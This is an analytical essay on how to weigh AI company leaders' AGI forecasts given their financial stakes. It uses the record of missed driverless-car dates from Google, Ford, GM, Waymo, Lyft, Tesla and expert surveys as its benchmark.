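# How far to discount AI companies' AGI dates: lessons from driverless-car forecasts

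## Company forecasts, financial stakes and the driverless-car comparison

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. People disagree about when it will exist, and some of the most widely quoted dates come from the heads of companies trying to build it. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he now expected it in two to three years. Earlier in the year he had been saying three to five, according to a Chinese news report on the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

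Hassabis's forecast of "two to three years" might carry real information, because he sees internal results that almost nobody outside Google sees. But he also runs a laboratory whose parent company sells AI, and a second company, the drug developer Isomorphic Labs, that raised $2.1 billion from investors in May 2026. A listener can't tell from the forecast alone how much of it comes from the results and how much from his business interests.

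The most common comparison is with driverless cars, whose developers spent years giving dates they mostly missed. Using this comparison properly first requires some vocabulary.

### Reading a dated forecast

A forecast's horizon is the time between the day someone makes it and the date they predict. Hassabis's October horizon puts AGI between October 2028 and October 2029. In June, at Stanford's business school, he had said three to five years, give or take one. Leaving aside the extra year, that meant between June 2029 and June 2031. In four months, the near end of his window became eight months earlier and the far end twenty months earlier. Horizons should always be converted to dates because they are misleading on their own. Someone who says "three years" in both 2026 and 2027 sounds consistent but has pushed the date back by a year.

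AGI forecasts often lack a usable resolution criterion, the stated test for whether a forecast has come true. 澎湃新闻 gives Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* gives it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system might meet the second definition years before the first, so anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 will need to know which he meant. OpenAI's definition, as quoted on Longterm Wiki, an online reference, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still be bad at many of the things human minds do outside paid work.

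This problem became real in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the line quoted in the headline of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, pointed out that announcing an era is different from measuring AGI and finding that Astra passed, and called the model "proto-AGI". An old forecast of AGI by 2026 could arguably be scored as right based on Brockman's statement, but it would be wrong by Bauschard's assessment. The only fair way to score such forecasts is to use the definition each forecaster was using at the time.

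The date a capability exists is also distinct from the date it changes the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that when GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected it to upend the software business quickly, and that he had been wrong about the speed. People kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways, and he said everyone's timelines had been too aggressive (凤凰网, *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录*, 2026). His admission concerns how fast an economy absorbs AI, so it shouldn't be counted as a missed forecast of how fast the models would improve.

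### Who gains from which date

An interested party is a forecaster whose income, wealth, funding or standing depends on what other people believe about the forecast. A chief executive can gain if people believe a predicted AGI date, years before anyone finds out whether it was accurate. Someone who has bet money on AGI by 2029 also has a stake, but collects only if the date turns out to be right, and so has a reason to be careful.

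The most obvious way a company gains from an earlier AGI date is through its share value. Investors pay less for profits that are further off. If they want a return of 10% a year, a dollar of profit three years away is worth about 75 cents today, and a dollar ten years away about 39 cents. At that rate, if AGI is expected in three years rather than ten, the same eventual profits are worth nearly twice as much now. This matters a lot to a company preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has been weighing when to do so, and *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) discusses both the timing of its stock market listing and the danger AI poses to humanity.

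Private fundraising works in much the same way. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis based his shorter date partly on Isomorphic's progress. The company had raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors and was still planning its first human trial. So the laboratory results that support the forecast are also what the investors are paying for. That doesn't make them bad evidence, and someone who sincerely expected AGI in two years would presumably be raising money too. But a listener should want to see the results as well as the date Hassabis draws from them.

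Hiring and sales also give companies a reason to forecast early dates, though a slightly less reliable one. A researcher paid partly in shares has a reason to join whichever company seems closest to AGI. Altman told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. At the same event, Outlook Business reported, he said that more than 100 million people in India use ChatGPT every week, over a third of them students, and that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Customers who believe the 2028 forecast have a reason to get used to the product now, but some might instead wait for a better version, so it isn't certain that early dates help sales.

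Other stakes favour late dates, or dates too vague to check. Shareholders can sue over promises, which gives executives a reason to hedge. Altman qualified his 2028 statement by saying, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," as quoted by Sharma in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*. Regulation could also favour late dates, because an executive who says AGI is two years off gives legislators a reason to act within two years. But in the same interview where Hassabis shortened his date, he argued that legislating before people understand the technology almost always produces the wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none. If a wish to keep legislators away were driving his forecasts, they should be getting longer. An executive who wants public money or quick permits for data centres, on the other hand, benefits from making AGI seem urgent.

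Companies also like to beat expectations, which is easier when expectations are low. In January 2025, amid online rumours that OpenAI had already made a breakthrough in secret, Altman asked fans to lower their expectations, as Fortune (2025) reported. Earlier that month, he had written on his blog that he was confident the company knew how to build AGI. These statements are consistent, because customers will soon judge the next product, which gives the company a reason to be modest about it, whereas a claim about AGI has no delivery date. One would expect the same person to be cautious about the near term and bold about the long term, so caution about the next product does not prove that the claims about AGI are sober.

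Contracts can also affect how freely a company uses the term AGI. Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences, so using the word loosely could have been expensive. Brockman noted at the Astra briefing that this provision was gone. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. That seems right about the incentive, but it doesn't establish how good the model is.

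On balance, the people running AI companies probably give AGI dates that are too early. This is only a guess, because several of these stakes can influence one person at once and their sizes can't be looked up. The way to test this guess is to check how past forecasts by people in the same position turned out.

People outside the companies have stakes as well. A group that campaigns on the dangers of AI will find it easier to raise donations and get a minister's attention if AGI is three years away than if it is thirty. Agreement between a safety campaigner and a chief executive on a short date is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even though they want opposite things done about it. Sceptics have reputations to protect in the other direction. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 blog post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reminded readers that he had been doubting the promises about driverless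 cars for over two years. He also said that he had put AGI at the year 2200 in a survey of 18 people, and wished he had put 2300. AGI in 2029 would embarrass anyone with that on the record. Smaller stakes are common too, but having a stake doesn't determine what a person will conclude. Bauschard's post on Astra opens with a notice for a talk he was about to give on preparing students for the AGI era, yet he concluded that Astra had not been shown to be AGI.

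### Two ways to discount a date

People often say that they discount what chief executives say about AGI. They can mean two quite different things by it.

Suppose that in late 2026 an executive says AGI will arrive in late 2028. One listener reasons that company forecasts are always too early and triples the horizon from two years to six, which moves the date to 2032. This listener still takes the statement seriously. If the executive had said 2030, the same rule would have turned four years into twelve and given 2038.

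Another listener reasons that this executive would have said 2028 whatever the facts were. Suppose this listener had already put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 20%, so that it arrives by then in 20 of 100 equally likely scenarios. The executive says "2028" in 19 of those 20 and in 72 of the other 80, because the company needs investors in all of them. AGI therefore arrives in time in 19 of the 91 scenarios where the executive says "2028", or about 21%, so the statement raises the listener's estimate by one percentage point. If the executive said "2028" in only 16 of the 80 scenarios where it is false, the statement would raise the estimate to 54%.

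Moving the date makes sense when a forecaster is wrong by a fairly steady amount, just as a clock that runs ten minutes fast is still useful if you know it's fast. If the forecaster's dates don't vary much with the evidence, no correction will make them useful, and it makes more sense to give the statement less weight. Adding years for early bias always puts AGI later than the executive said. Ignoring the executive leaves listeners with the date they already expected, such as 2027, even if that is earlier than the executive's date.

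### Why driverless cars

Choosing between those two kinds of discount requires a record of past forecasts, and driverless cars have the fullest record of any AI technology. Companies with a lot of money at stake named calendar years, and enough of those years have passed to check the forecasts. Brooks went further in 2019, arguing that AGI can't come before cars that can drive themselves anywhere, because a machine with human-level abilities could certainly drive a car. He relied on Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's driverless-car project, who expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years. Not everyone accepts the comparison. Cars have to be safe around pedestrians from the first day, and each one has to be built, while a company can send new software to millions of people overnight. And if AGI means the ability to do intellectual work, it isn't obvious that it has to include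 driving.

The car forecasts also have a problem with definitions. Strictly, a driverless service gives rides to the public with nobody in the car who is responsible for driving or stopping it. A service with a safety driver or safety monitor, an employee in the car who can take over or stop it, isn't driverless, however rarely that employee intervenes. Engineers grade the technology from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the person may look away but has to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no such person but works only in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car can go anywhere a human driver could.

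Brooks would call something an autonomous taxi only if the driver's seat was empty, members of the public chose the destination and paid, and it ran on ordinary streets full of human drivers. By his account, nothing in the world met even the first condition in May 2019. A shuttle on trial at a beach in South Australia carried two stewards for eight passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, let only 400 pre-approved people use its trial in Phoenix.

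In the comments under Brooks's post, one reader pointed out that Urmson had also predicted small deployments within five years, with the 30 to 50 years covering the spread after that. The reader took this to mean Level 4 cars in chosen areas fairly soon. Brooks replied that Urmson's long figure was for Level 5 and that the early deployments would be much more limited. Urmson's forecast could therefore put driverless cars five years away or as many as fifty, depending on the level of automation meant.

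## Collecting what companies predicted about driverless cars

Many company forecasts about driverless cars are as ambiguous as Urmson's, and most people know them only from headlines or later summaries. It's worth checking the executives' original words before scoring the forecasts.

### What to record

A fair list quotes each original statement exactly and records who made it, the day they made it, the date it named and any conditions. It also notes whether the statement was a goal, a plan or a forecast. A goal is a result the speaker wants, a plan is a course of action the company has chosen and usually started paying for, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A chief executive can set a goal while privately giving it a one-in-five chance, so missing it doesn't prove that the executive believed anything false.

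Remarks by Google co-founder Sergey Brin show how much depends on the wording. On 25 September 2012, California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing driverless cars, and Brin talked about when the public would get them. The local paper, the Mountain View Voice (2012), quoted him most fully. Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. He said a "broad subset" of Google's staff would test the cars within the next year, and the general public would have them "several years after that".

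Other writers reported quite different dates from the same event. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade, and that Google had no plans to build cars itself. The Los Angeles Times, in *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California*, reported only that the cars could be safe on public streets within a handful of years. Five days later, Naughton (2012), in *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles*, described an announced intention to bring the cars to market in five years. Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) turned this into a prediction of robot cars for everyone within five years, and the technology site eTeknix went further with the headline *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*.

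Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected such statements between 2012 and 2017, lists the Google car as reaching the market no later than 2018. Its compiler apparently allowed a year for the staff tests and then five more. Brin's remarks that day thus led to deadlines of 2017, 2018 and 2022, for events ranging from a ride in a driverless car to roads full of them. The most defensible entry is a forecast that people outside Google could ride in one by about September 2017, though Brin didn't specify how many people or where.

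### How goals and plans become forecasts

In August 2016 Ford announced its "intent" to have a Level 4 car, without steering wheel or pedals, in commercial operation in 2021. Ford would build the car in high volumes for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. The announcement ended with the usual legal warning that results could differ materially from current expectations. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) used "intends" in its opening sentence but not in its headline. *Ford Promises Full-Autonomous Car in 2021*, in the magazine Mobility Engineering, did much the same.

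Ford, like the headline writers, left the limits of its forecast out of a title. By March 2018, a page on its website was titled "Ford will have a fully autonomous vehicle in operation by 2021". Further down, the company called this an "ambitious goal" and explained that the car would work only within geofenced areas, meaning zones with fixed boundaries. Ford's date is best listed as a plan, because the company was spending money to meet it. *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, a survey of eleven carmakers by the AI research firm Emerj, records a $1 billion investment in the start-up Argo AI in 2017.

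Ford's earlier dates were slightly bolder. According to Driverless Future, its chief executive, Mark Fields, said in February 2015 that fully autonomous cars would be on the market within five years, but was reluctant to claim that Ford would have one. A year later, its head of product development expected Level 4 cars by 2020. When Ford committed to a car of its own, it gave 2021 as the date. In 2019 the next chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", and said that Ford's would have narrow, geofenced uses. Ford's website had already mentioned the geofencing the year before, so Hackett was not announcing a new limit.

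General Motors attached a condition to its best-known date for driverless cars, but headlines soon left it out. In November 2017 its president, Dan Ammann, told investors that "if we continue on the current rate of change" GM would be ready to deploy driverless cars in 2019, at large scale and in the most complex environments. SupplyChainBrain quoted the whole sentence. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* presented the date as a goal, but SiliconANGLE's *General Motors will launch its own self-driving taxi service in 2019* (2017) presented it as certain.

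Ammann's condition makes his forecast hard to score. If the cars weren't ready in 2019, GM could say that the rate of change hadn't continued, and outsiders had no good way to measure that rate. GM also put no number on "large scale." The news agency AP noted that executives didn't name the cities or say how many cars GM would deploy. They did specify that there would be no human backup driver, which makes the statement more useful than most because a service with safety drivers wouldn't count as a success.

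Two months later GM asked the US Department of Transportation for permission to put the Cruise AV, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, on the road in 2019. Cruise was GM's driverless-car subsidiary. Fortune (2018) explained that GM needed permission because federal rules assumed a human driver and required, for example, an airbag in the steering wheel. The public radio station KWBU's headline was *GM Says Car With No Steering Wheel Or Pedals Ready For Streets In 2019* (2018). GM had encouraged this reading with a picture caption in its announcement, reprinted in Style Magazine's *Meet the Cruise AV* (2018), which described how the car would operate "when it goes on the road in 2019".

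In January 2022, WRAL TechWire (2022) recalled a claim that GM would be mass-producing fully autonomous vehicles by the end of 2019. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, gave a similar version. Both left out the condition and the request for permission. GM still missed the date. In 2019 Ammann, who was by then running Cruise, postponed driverless service in San Francisco past the end of the year to allow more testing.

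GM's later forecasts also became firmer as they were repeated. In October 2021 GM said Cruise had the "potential" to bring in $50 billion of revenue a year by the end of the decade. Four months later S&P Global reported that the chief executive, Mary Barra, had said Cruise "should" generate that much. In January 2022 Barra said at the Consumer Electronics Show that GM aimed to deliver a self-driving car for private buyers "as soon as the middle of this decade", according to Broadband Breakfast's *GM Aims for First Delivery of Personal Autonomous Vehicle by Mid-Decade* (2022). She was giving the earliest possible date, but the headline of Silicon UK's *GM To Introduce Personal Autonomous Car By 2025* (2022) made it a deadline. GM gave up Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, S&P Global reported.

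### The other main companies

In October 2015, Urmson, as head of Google's project, gave one of the most repeated dates. When reporters asked when people might be able to buy a driverless car, Urmson mentioned having a 12-year-old son and added, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Californians can get a licence at 16, so Fortune (2015) took this as a four-year horizon, ending in 2019, although Urmson had called it a goal.

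In March 2018 Waymo announced an order of electric Jaguars. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) promised "up to 20,000" cars in the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. Its partner, Jaguar Land Rover (2018), said up to 20,000 would be built in the first two years of production, and called the million trips "potential". Fortune (2018) reported that the cars would join the fleet from 2020, which puts the full 20,000 at about 2022, but GearBrain reported that Waymo intended to add all 20,000 by 2020.

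Waymo's announcement is a plan for a fleet, with an upper bound on what the fleet could do, so it shouldn't go on a list as a forecast of a million rides a day. "Up to 20,000" is a ceiling, and strictly, a fleet of 50 cars would satisfy it. For 20,000 cars to provide a million trips a day, each would have to make 50, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no allowance for charging, cleaning or quiet hours. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, used the word "theoretically", as The Robot Report also noted.

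Lyft is the clearest case of a company making a bold forecast in its own words. In September 2016 its co-founder, John Zimmer, wrote in *The Third Transportation Revolution* that within five years a fully autonomous fleet "will provide the majority of Lyft rides across the country". He attached no conditions, and anyone with Lyft's ride data could check the result. Claims Journal (2016) reported that Lyft was then testing cars with GM in San Francisco and Phoenix. In April 2021, five months before the deadline, Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary, according to Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021* (2021).

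Uber is harder to classify. Driverless Future lists an August 2015 tweet in which Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, indicated that the company's fleet would be driverless by 2030. Uber later announced plans to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet, but that is a purchase plan rather than a forecast, and it gives only a maximum.

Nissan's Carlos Ghosn said in January 2013 that driverless cars would be ready by the end of the decade, and that August the company announced that consumers would be able to buy fully autonomous cars by 2020. In a later interview, Ghosn distinguished between autonomous and driverless cars, which these statements had not done. He gave 2020 for an autonomous car in city conditions and "probably 2025 for the driverless car". Recording that interview as a 2020 forecast for driverless cars would make the date five years too early.

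In 2016 BMW, working with Intel and the camera company Mobileye, aimed to get "highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021". Elmar Frickenstein, the executive in charge, said this meant Level 3 by 2021, with Level 4 or 5 possible. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, spoke of an "ambition" for 2021, and only for motorways. Rinehart reports a bolder prediction from Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose senior vice-president, Wang Jing, announced in 2015 that it would offer self-driving cars to Chinese consumers by 2020.

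The table below lists the main statements, except Tesla's. For many of the early ones, it relies on Driverless Future's summaries. These name an original source, but their headings often overstate what the speaker said. For example, according to one heading, Volkswagen expected self-driving cars by 2019, but the executive concerned never claimed they would be Volkswagens.

| Made | Speaker | Event and date named | Limits or conditions | Kind | Source |
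|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People able to experience driverless cars, by about 2017 | Staff would test them first | Forecast | Mountain View Voice |
| Jan 2013 | Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | Driverless cars ready by 2020 | None recorded | Forecast | Driverless Future |
| Aug 2013 | Andy Palmer, Nissan | Fully autonomous cars on sale by 2020 | City traffic included | Plan | Driverless Future |
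| Jan 2014 | Dieter Zetsche, Daimler | Fully autonomous cars on the market by 2025 | "Could be" available | Forecast | Driverless Future |
| Oct 2014 | Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover | Fully autonomous driving by 2024 | None recorded | Forecast | Driverless Future |
| 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers by 2020 | None recorded | Plan | Rinehart |
| Aug 2015 | Travis Kalanick, Uber | Uber's fleet driverless by 2030 | None recorded | Forecast | Driverless Future |
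| Oct 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Son won't need a licence, 2019 | None | Goal | Fortune |
| Jan 2016 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | Large numbers on the road by 2019, mass production by 2021 | None recorded | Forecast | Driverless Future |
| About 2016 | Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | Autonomous in cities 2020, driverless 2025 | "Probably", for 2025 | Forecast | Emerj |
| 2016 | BMW, Intel and Mobileye | Highly and fully automated driving in production by 2021 | Level 3 would count | Goal | Emerj |
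| About 2016 | Håkan Samuelsson, Volvo | Fully autonomous driving by 2021 | Motorways only | Goal | Emerj |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | High-volume Level 4 car in commercial service, 2021 | Ride-hailing or ride-sharing | Plan | Ford |
| Sep 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides autonomous by 2021 | None | Forecast | Zimmer |
| Oct 2017 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Fully autonomous cars on the road by late 2021 | None recorded | Forecast | Driverless Future |
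| Nov 2017 | Dan Ammann, GM | Ready for large-scale deployment in 2019 | If the rate of change continued | Conditional forecast | SupplyChainBrain |
| Jan 2018 | GM | Car without steering wheel on the road in 2019 | Federal permission | Plan | Style Magazine |
| Mar 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, by about 2022 | A ceiling; "next few years" | Plan | Waymo |
| Oct 2021 | GM | Cruise revenue of $50 billion a year by the end of the decade | "Potential" | Goal | GM |
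| Jan 2022 | Mary Barra, GM | Self-driving car for private buyers, mid-decade | "As soon as" | Goal | Broadband Breakfast |

The predicted dates cluster around 2019 to 2021, but they refer to very different events. *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* (Robotics and Automation News, 2018) reports that the accounting firm BDO averaged company predictions in 2018 and got 11 June 2021, at around two in the morning, for carmakers and 14 March 2020 for ride-hailing firms and suppliers. The hour was presumably a joke, but even the average year means little if one company is talking about motorways and another about taxis without steering wheels.

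### Checking the list against Brooks's chart

In March 2017, Rodney Brooks charted industry executives' public predictions of when driverless cars would arrive. Each entry gives the year the executive made the prediction and the year predicted. Brooks (2023) explains in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* that he colours the predicted year pink if it passes without the event, and adds an orange arrow if the same source has since revised the date. Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that none of the predictions had come true, even late. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the same result for the end of 2024.

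The chart also helps to check whether a list has missed any predictions. Brooks mentions Ford's 2021 date and entries for 2024 and 2025, two years that had not yet arrived when he wrote. The table includes all three years, with Jaguar Land Rover at 2024 and Daimler at 2025.

The comparison also shows gaps in the chart. It can't have had an entry for 2022 or 2023, because no year turned pink at the end of 2022 and the next ones due were 2024 and 2025. Driverless Future lists a forecast for each of the missing years. Intel's chief technology officer said in October 2012 that driverless cars would be available within ten years, and Driverless Future assigns a 2014 Tesla forecast to 2023. Brooks might have entered the Tesla forecast under an earlier year, because its date depends on whether one includes time for regulators. The chart also stops too early to include GM's 2019 date and Waymo's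 Jaguars.

Retellings make even this chart look more clear-cut than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) introduced Brooks's scorecard by saying that companies had predicted self-driving cars "no later than 2022", but some of the executives on the chart had given dates as late as 2024 or 2025.

### Tesla, 2013 to 2026

This section covers Tesla separately because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has given more dates than anyone else, with more than thirty on record between 2013 and early 2026. These are some of the main ones.

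| Made | What Musk forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Teslas able to drive 90% of miles themselves | "Within three years" |
| Oct 2014 | Passengers can sleep and wake up at their destination | Five or six years, plus two or three for regulators |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About two years |
| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 |
| Feb 2019 | "Feature complete" self-driving, from car park to destination without intervention | "This year" |
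| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | "Next year for sure" |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | "This year" |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | "This year" |
| Oct 2024 | Driving without supervision in Texas and California | "Next year" |
| Jul 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for probably half the US population | End of 2025 |
| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 |

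Musk missed every date in the table that had passed by mid-2026. The first three forecasts have horizons of two to about six years, excluding time for regulatory approval. From October 2016 onwards, no horizon in the table is longer than about 20 months. Every year from 2018 to 2026, Musk predicted some version of full autonomy for that year or the next. An honest forecaster who kept finding the problem harder than expected might do this for a few years, but after eight years, another forecast of "this year" is little evidence of when full autonomy will arrive.

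The versions differ, though, and a fair list should record them separately. "Feature complete" could describe a car that attempts every kind of driving but does some of it badly. In January 2021 Musk was "highly confident" of something much harder, a car more reliable than a human driver by the end of that year. The coast-to-coast drive was only a demonstration, and Musk introduced it as a goal, though he felt "pretty good" about it. In February 2018, after missing the deadline, he thought Tesla could probably make the drive in three months, or "six months at the outside".

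Tesla's promise of a million robotaxis was the most specific. The number was less absurd than it sounds, because Tesla didn't have to build a million taxis. It expected a software update to make cars it had already sold fully self-driving. Musk said regulators wouldn't have approved the robotaxis everywhere, but the forecast already took that into account, so it doesn't excuse the miss. In January 2023 Brooks believed the number on the road was "still solidly zero".

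Musk's confidence varied. In February 2019 he said his forecast was "not a question mark". In July 2023 he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time", and in October 2024 he admitted to being a little optimistic about time frames. Investors sued Tesla over the timelines, but a US judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that Musk's statements were corporate puffery, or vague optimism. The judge was applying a legal standard for fraud, and a statement that names a year and a number can still be scored as a forecast.

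Some of the forecasts came true. In October 2014 Musk expected Teslas to handle motorway driving the next year, and Tesla released its Autopilot system for motorways in October 2015. In August 2022 he hoped to release self-driving widely in the US by the end of the year. That November, Tesla offered a test version to every North American owner who had paid for it, although the driver still had to supervise. In June 2025 he said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by 28 June, and one did, covering about 15 miles with nobody aboard. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, started on schedule in April 2026, but very slowly.

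Musk's forecast for Tesla's ride service in Austin was right about the timing but wrong about supervision. In January 2025 he promised "unsupervised" paid rides there in June. The service opened on 22 June with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, who could press a button to stop the car.

The successful predictions all looked ahead about a year or less, and most were about things Tesla could do by deciding to do them, such as releasing software or starting a production line. Musk seems much better at predicting when Tesla will release something than how well it will work. This is based on only four or five cases, some of which count as successes only on a generous reading.

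Later sources also misstate Tesla's forecasts. Rinehart writes that in 2013 Musk predicted Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016, but omits that the prediction covered only 90% of miles. Driverless Future's heading for the 2014 forecast made it look more cautious than it was. Musk expected the technology by 2019 or 2020, but the heading gave 2023, which adds the longest allowance for regulators to the longest estimate for the technology.

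### Which statements get onto a list

The *Fortune* article about Urmson's son also mentioned that most car executives thought a commercial driverless car was a decade or more away. If that's right, the typical industry forecast in October 2015 was 2025 or later. Hardly any of those executives appear on the lists, and the listed forecasts from that year are mostly for 2018 to 2020.

Cautious remarks by famous people tend to be left out of the record too. In 2014 Brin talked about cars that come and fetch people when needed, then added, "This is all pretty speculative", and said Google was still working hard on the basics. 24/7 Wall St.'s headline was *Google Chief Sees End to Individual Car Ownership* (2014). Driverless Future's list includes Brin's 2012 forecast but not this remark. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or IT industries was even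 close to Level 5, but thought it very likely that several companies would have Level 4 cars in specific areas within a decade. A statement like that is hard to fit into a chart of arrival dates. A company that privately expected driverless cars to arrive in 2040 had no reason to announce it.

If reporters mostly cover the earliest predictions, an industry could look too optimistic even if it wasn't. Suppose ten executives guess 2017, 2019, 2021 and so on up to 2035, and the cars arrive in 2026, the average of their guesses. If reporters only write up the four earliest, the list averages 2020, and the industry seems six years too optimistic. The real lists are less lopsided, since they include Daimler's 2025 and Uber's 2030, but they probably lean early too.

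Lists compiled after the event have a further problem because the compiler knows which forecasts failed and may be looking for embarrassing ones. Brooks's chart and Driverless Future's page are less prone to this because both date from 2017 or earlier, when most of the deadlines were still in the future. Their compilers may have favoured bold forecasts but couldn't have picked them for being wrong.

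Musk presents the opposite problem of too many entries. If we pooled his thirty-odd statements with the twenty in the table above, most of the sample would be his. It makes more sense to count each speaker once, or to treat Musk's series separately. His series is also the closest here to a complete record of one executive's forecasts, so it is the least affected by reporters' choices about whom to quote.

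The list favors forecasts that were bold enough to make the news, so it would badly distort an estimate of what the whole car industry believed in 2016. But it is a reasonable comparison for the AGI dates people hear in 2026, because they usually hear those dates only if they were also bold enough to make the news. The list would be a poor guide to a date that an engineer gave when asked privately, with no audience in mind.

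## Collecting what people with less at stake predicted

Steven Underwood, a researcher at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, spent a year asking twenty experts in robotics, car engineering and transport when various automated vehicles would come on the market. He published their predictions in 2014 in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. None of the experts had to defend their answers in public. Comparing their dates with the companies' announcements gives some idea of how much a company's position affects its forecasts, provided the experts don't share the company's interests.

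### Surveys of engineers and executives

Underwood used the Delphi method, in which panellists fill in a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. His panel did this three times. In July 2014 he asked the same questions at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco, where 217 of about 560 people replied. In October he asked 157 people at an engineering conference in Detroit. The table gives the median dates from the panel and the symposium, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

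| System | Panel | Symposium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle in pedestrian areas | 2016 (2015–2017) | 2018 (2016–2020) |
| Motorway driving, with a driver who takes over on request | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 (2018–2020) |
| Motorway driving, where the car can stop safely by itself | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 (2018–2024) |
| Lorries driving in close convoy | 2020 (2019–2022) | 2020 (2019–2024) |
| High automation | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 (2024–2030) |
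| Full automation | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 (2027–2035) |

High automation here meant a Level 4 car that could drive on motorways and some ordinary streets. Full automation meant Level 5, for which Underwood's example was a robot taxi.

The symposium audience's answers are weaker support for the panel's dates than they seem, because Underwood had shown the audience the panel's results before they answered. The method may also partly explain the agreement within the panel. Across all the systems, nine answers were "never" in the first round, and only one was by the third. Underwood took this as growing confidence in the technology, but people also tend to give way when they find that few others share their doubts.

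Most of the experts came from the car industry, so they still had something at stake, though less than a chief executive. Their dates for motorways were close to what carmakers had already announced. Underwood's chart of those plans shows highway driving in the Nissan Leaf by 2018 and in the Lexus LS and Tesla Model S by 2020. Steven Shladover, a well-known sceptic about early dates, helped write the symposium's questionnaire, so it is unlikely that anyone designed the questions to produce hype.

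Underwood narrowed the range of dates to a single year when he spoke to the Detroit conference. "2020 is the date for introduction of all these systems," he said, according to WardsAuto (2014). That roughly fits the four simpler systems in the table, but not the two that could take a passenger across a city. The University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) gave 2020 only for motorway driving in cars that can stop safely by themselves, which over half the panel expected by then.

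People with technical training gave later dates than the public. *When will most cars drive fully automatically?* covers fifteen online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019, in which 18,970 people in 128 countries estimated when most cars in their own country would drive themselves. The median answer was 2030, compared with 2040 among respondents from a technical university. Members of the public who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than those who hadn't. They may just have been keener on technology, but company publicity could also have influenced them.

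Executives could be surprisingly cautious when they answered as a group. Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* reported a live poll of 300 executives from car, energy and technology companies at a summit held by the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance. The poll asked when US consumers would be able to buy a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere. Nearly 75% thought it wouldn't happen before 2030, including 40% who expected it after 2030, so the median answer was 2030. The poll doesn't flatly contradict the companies that were promising driverless services for around 2020, because a Level 5 car is much harder to build than a driverless taxi for one district. But those promises gave the impression that driverless cars would arrive much sooner than the executives expected.

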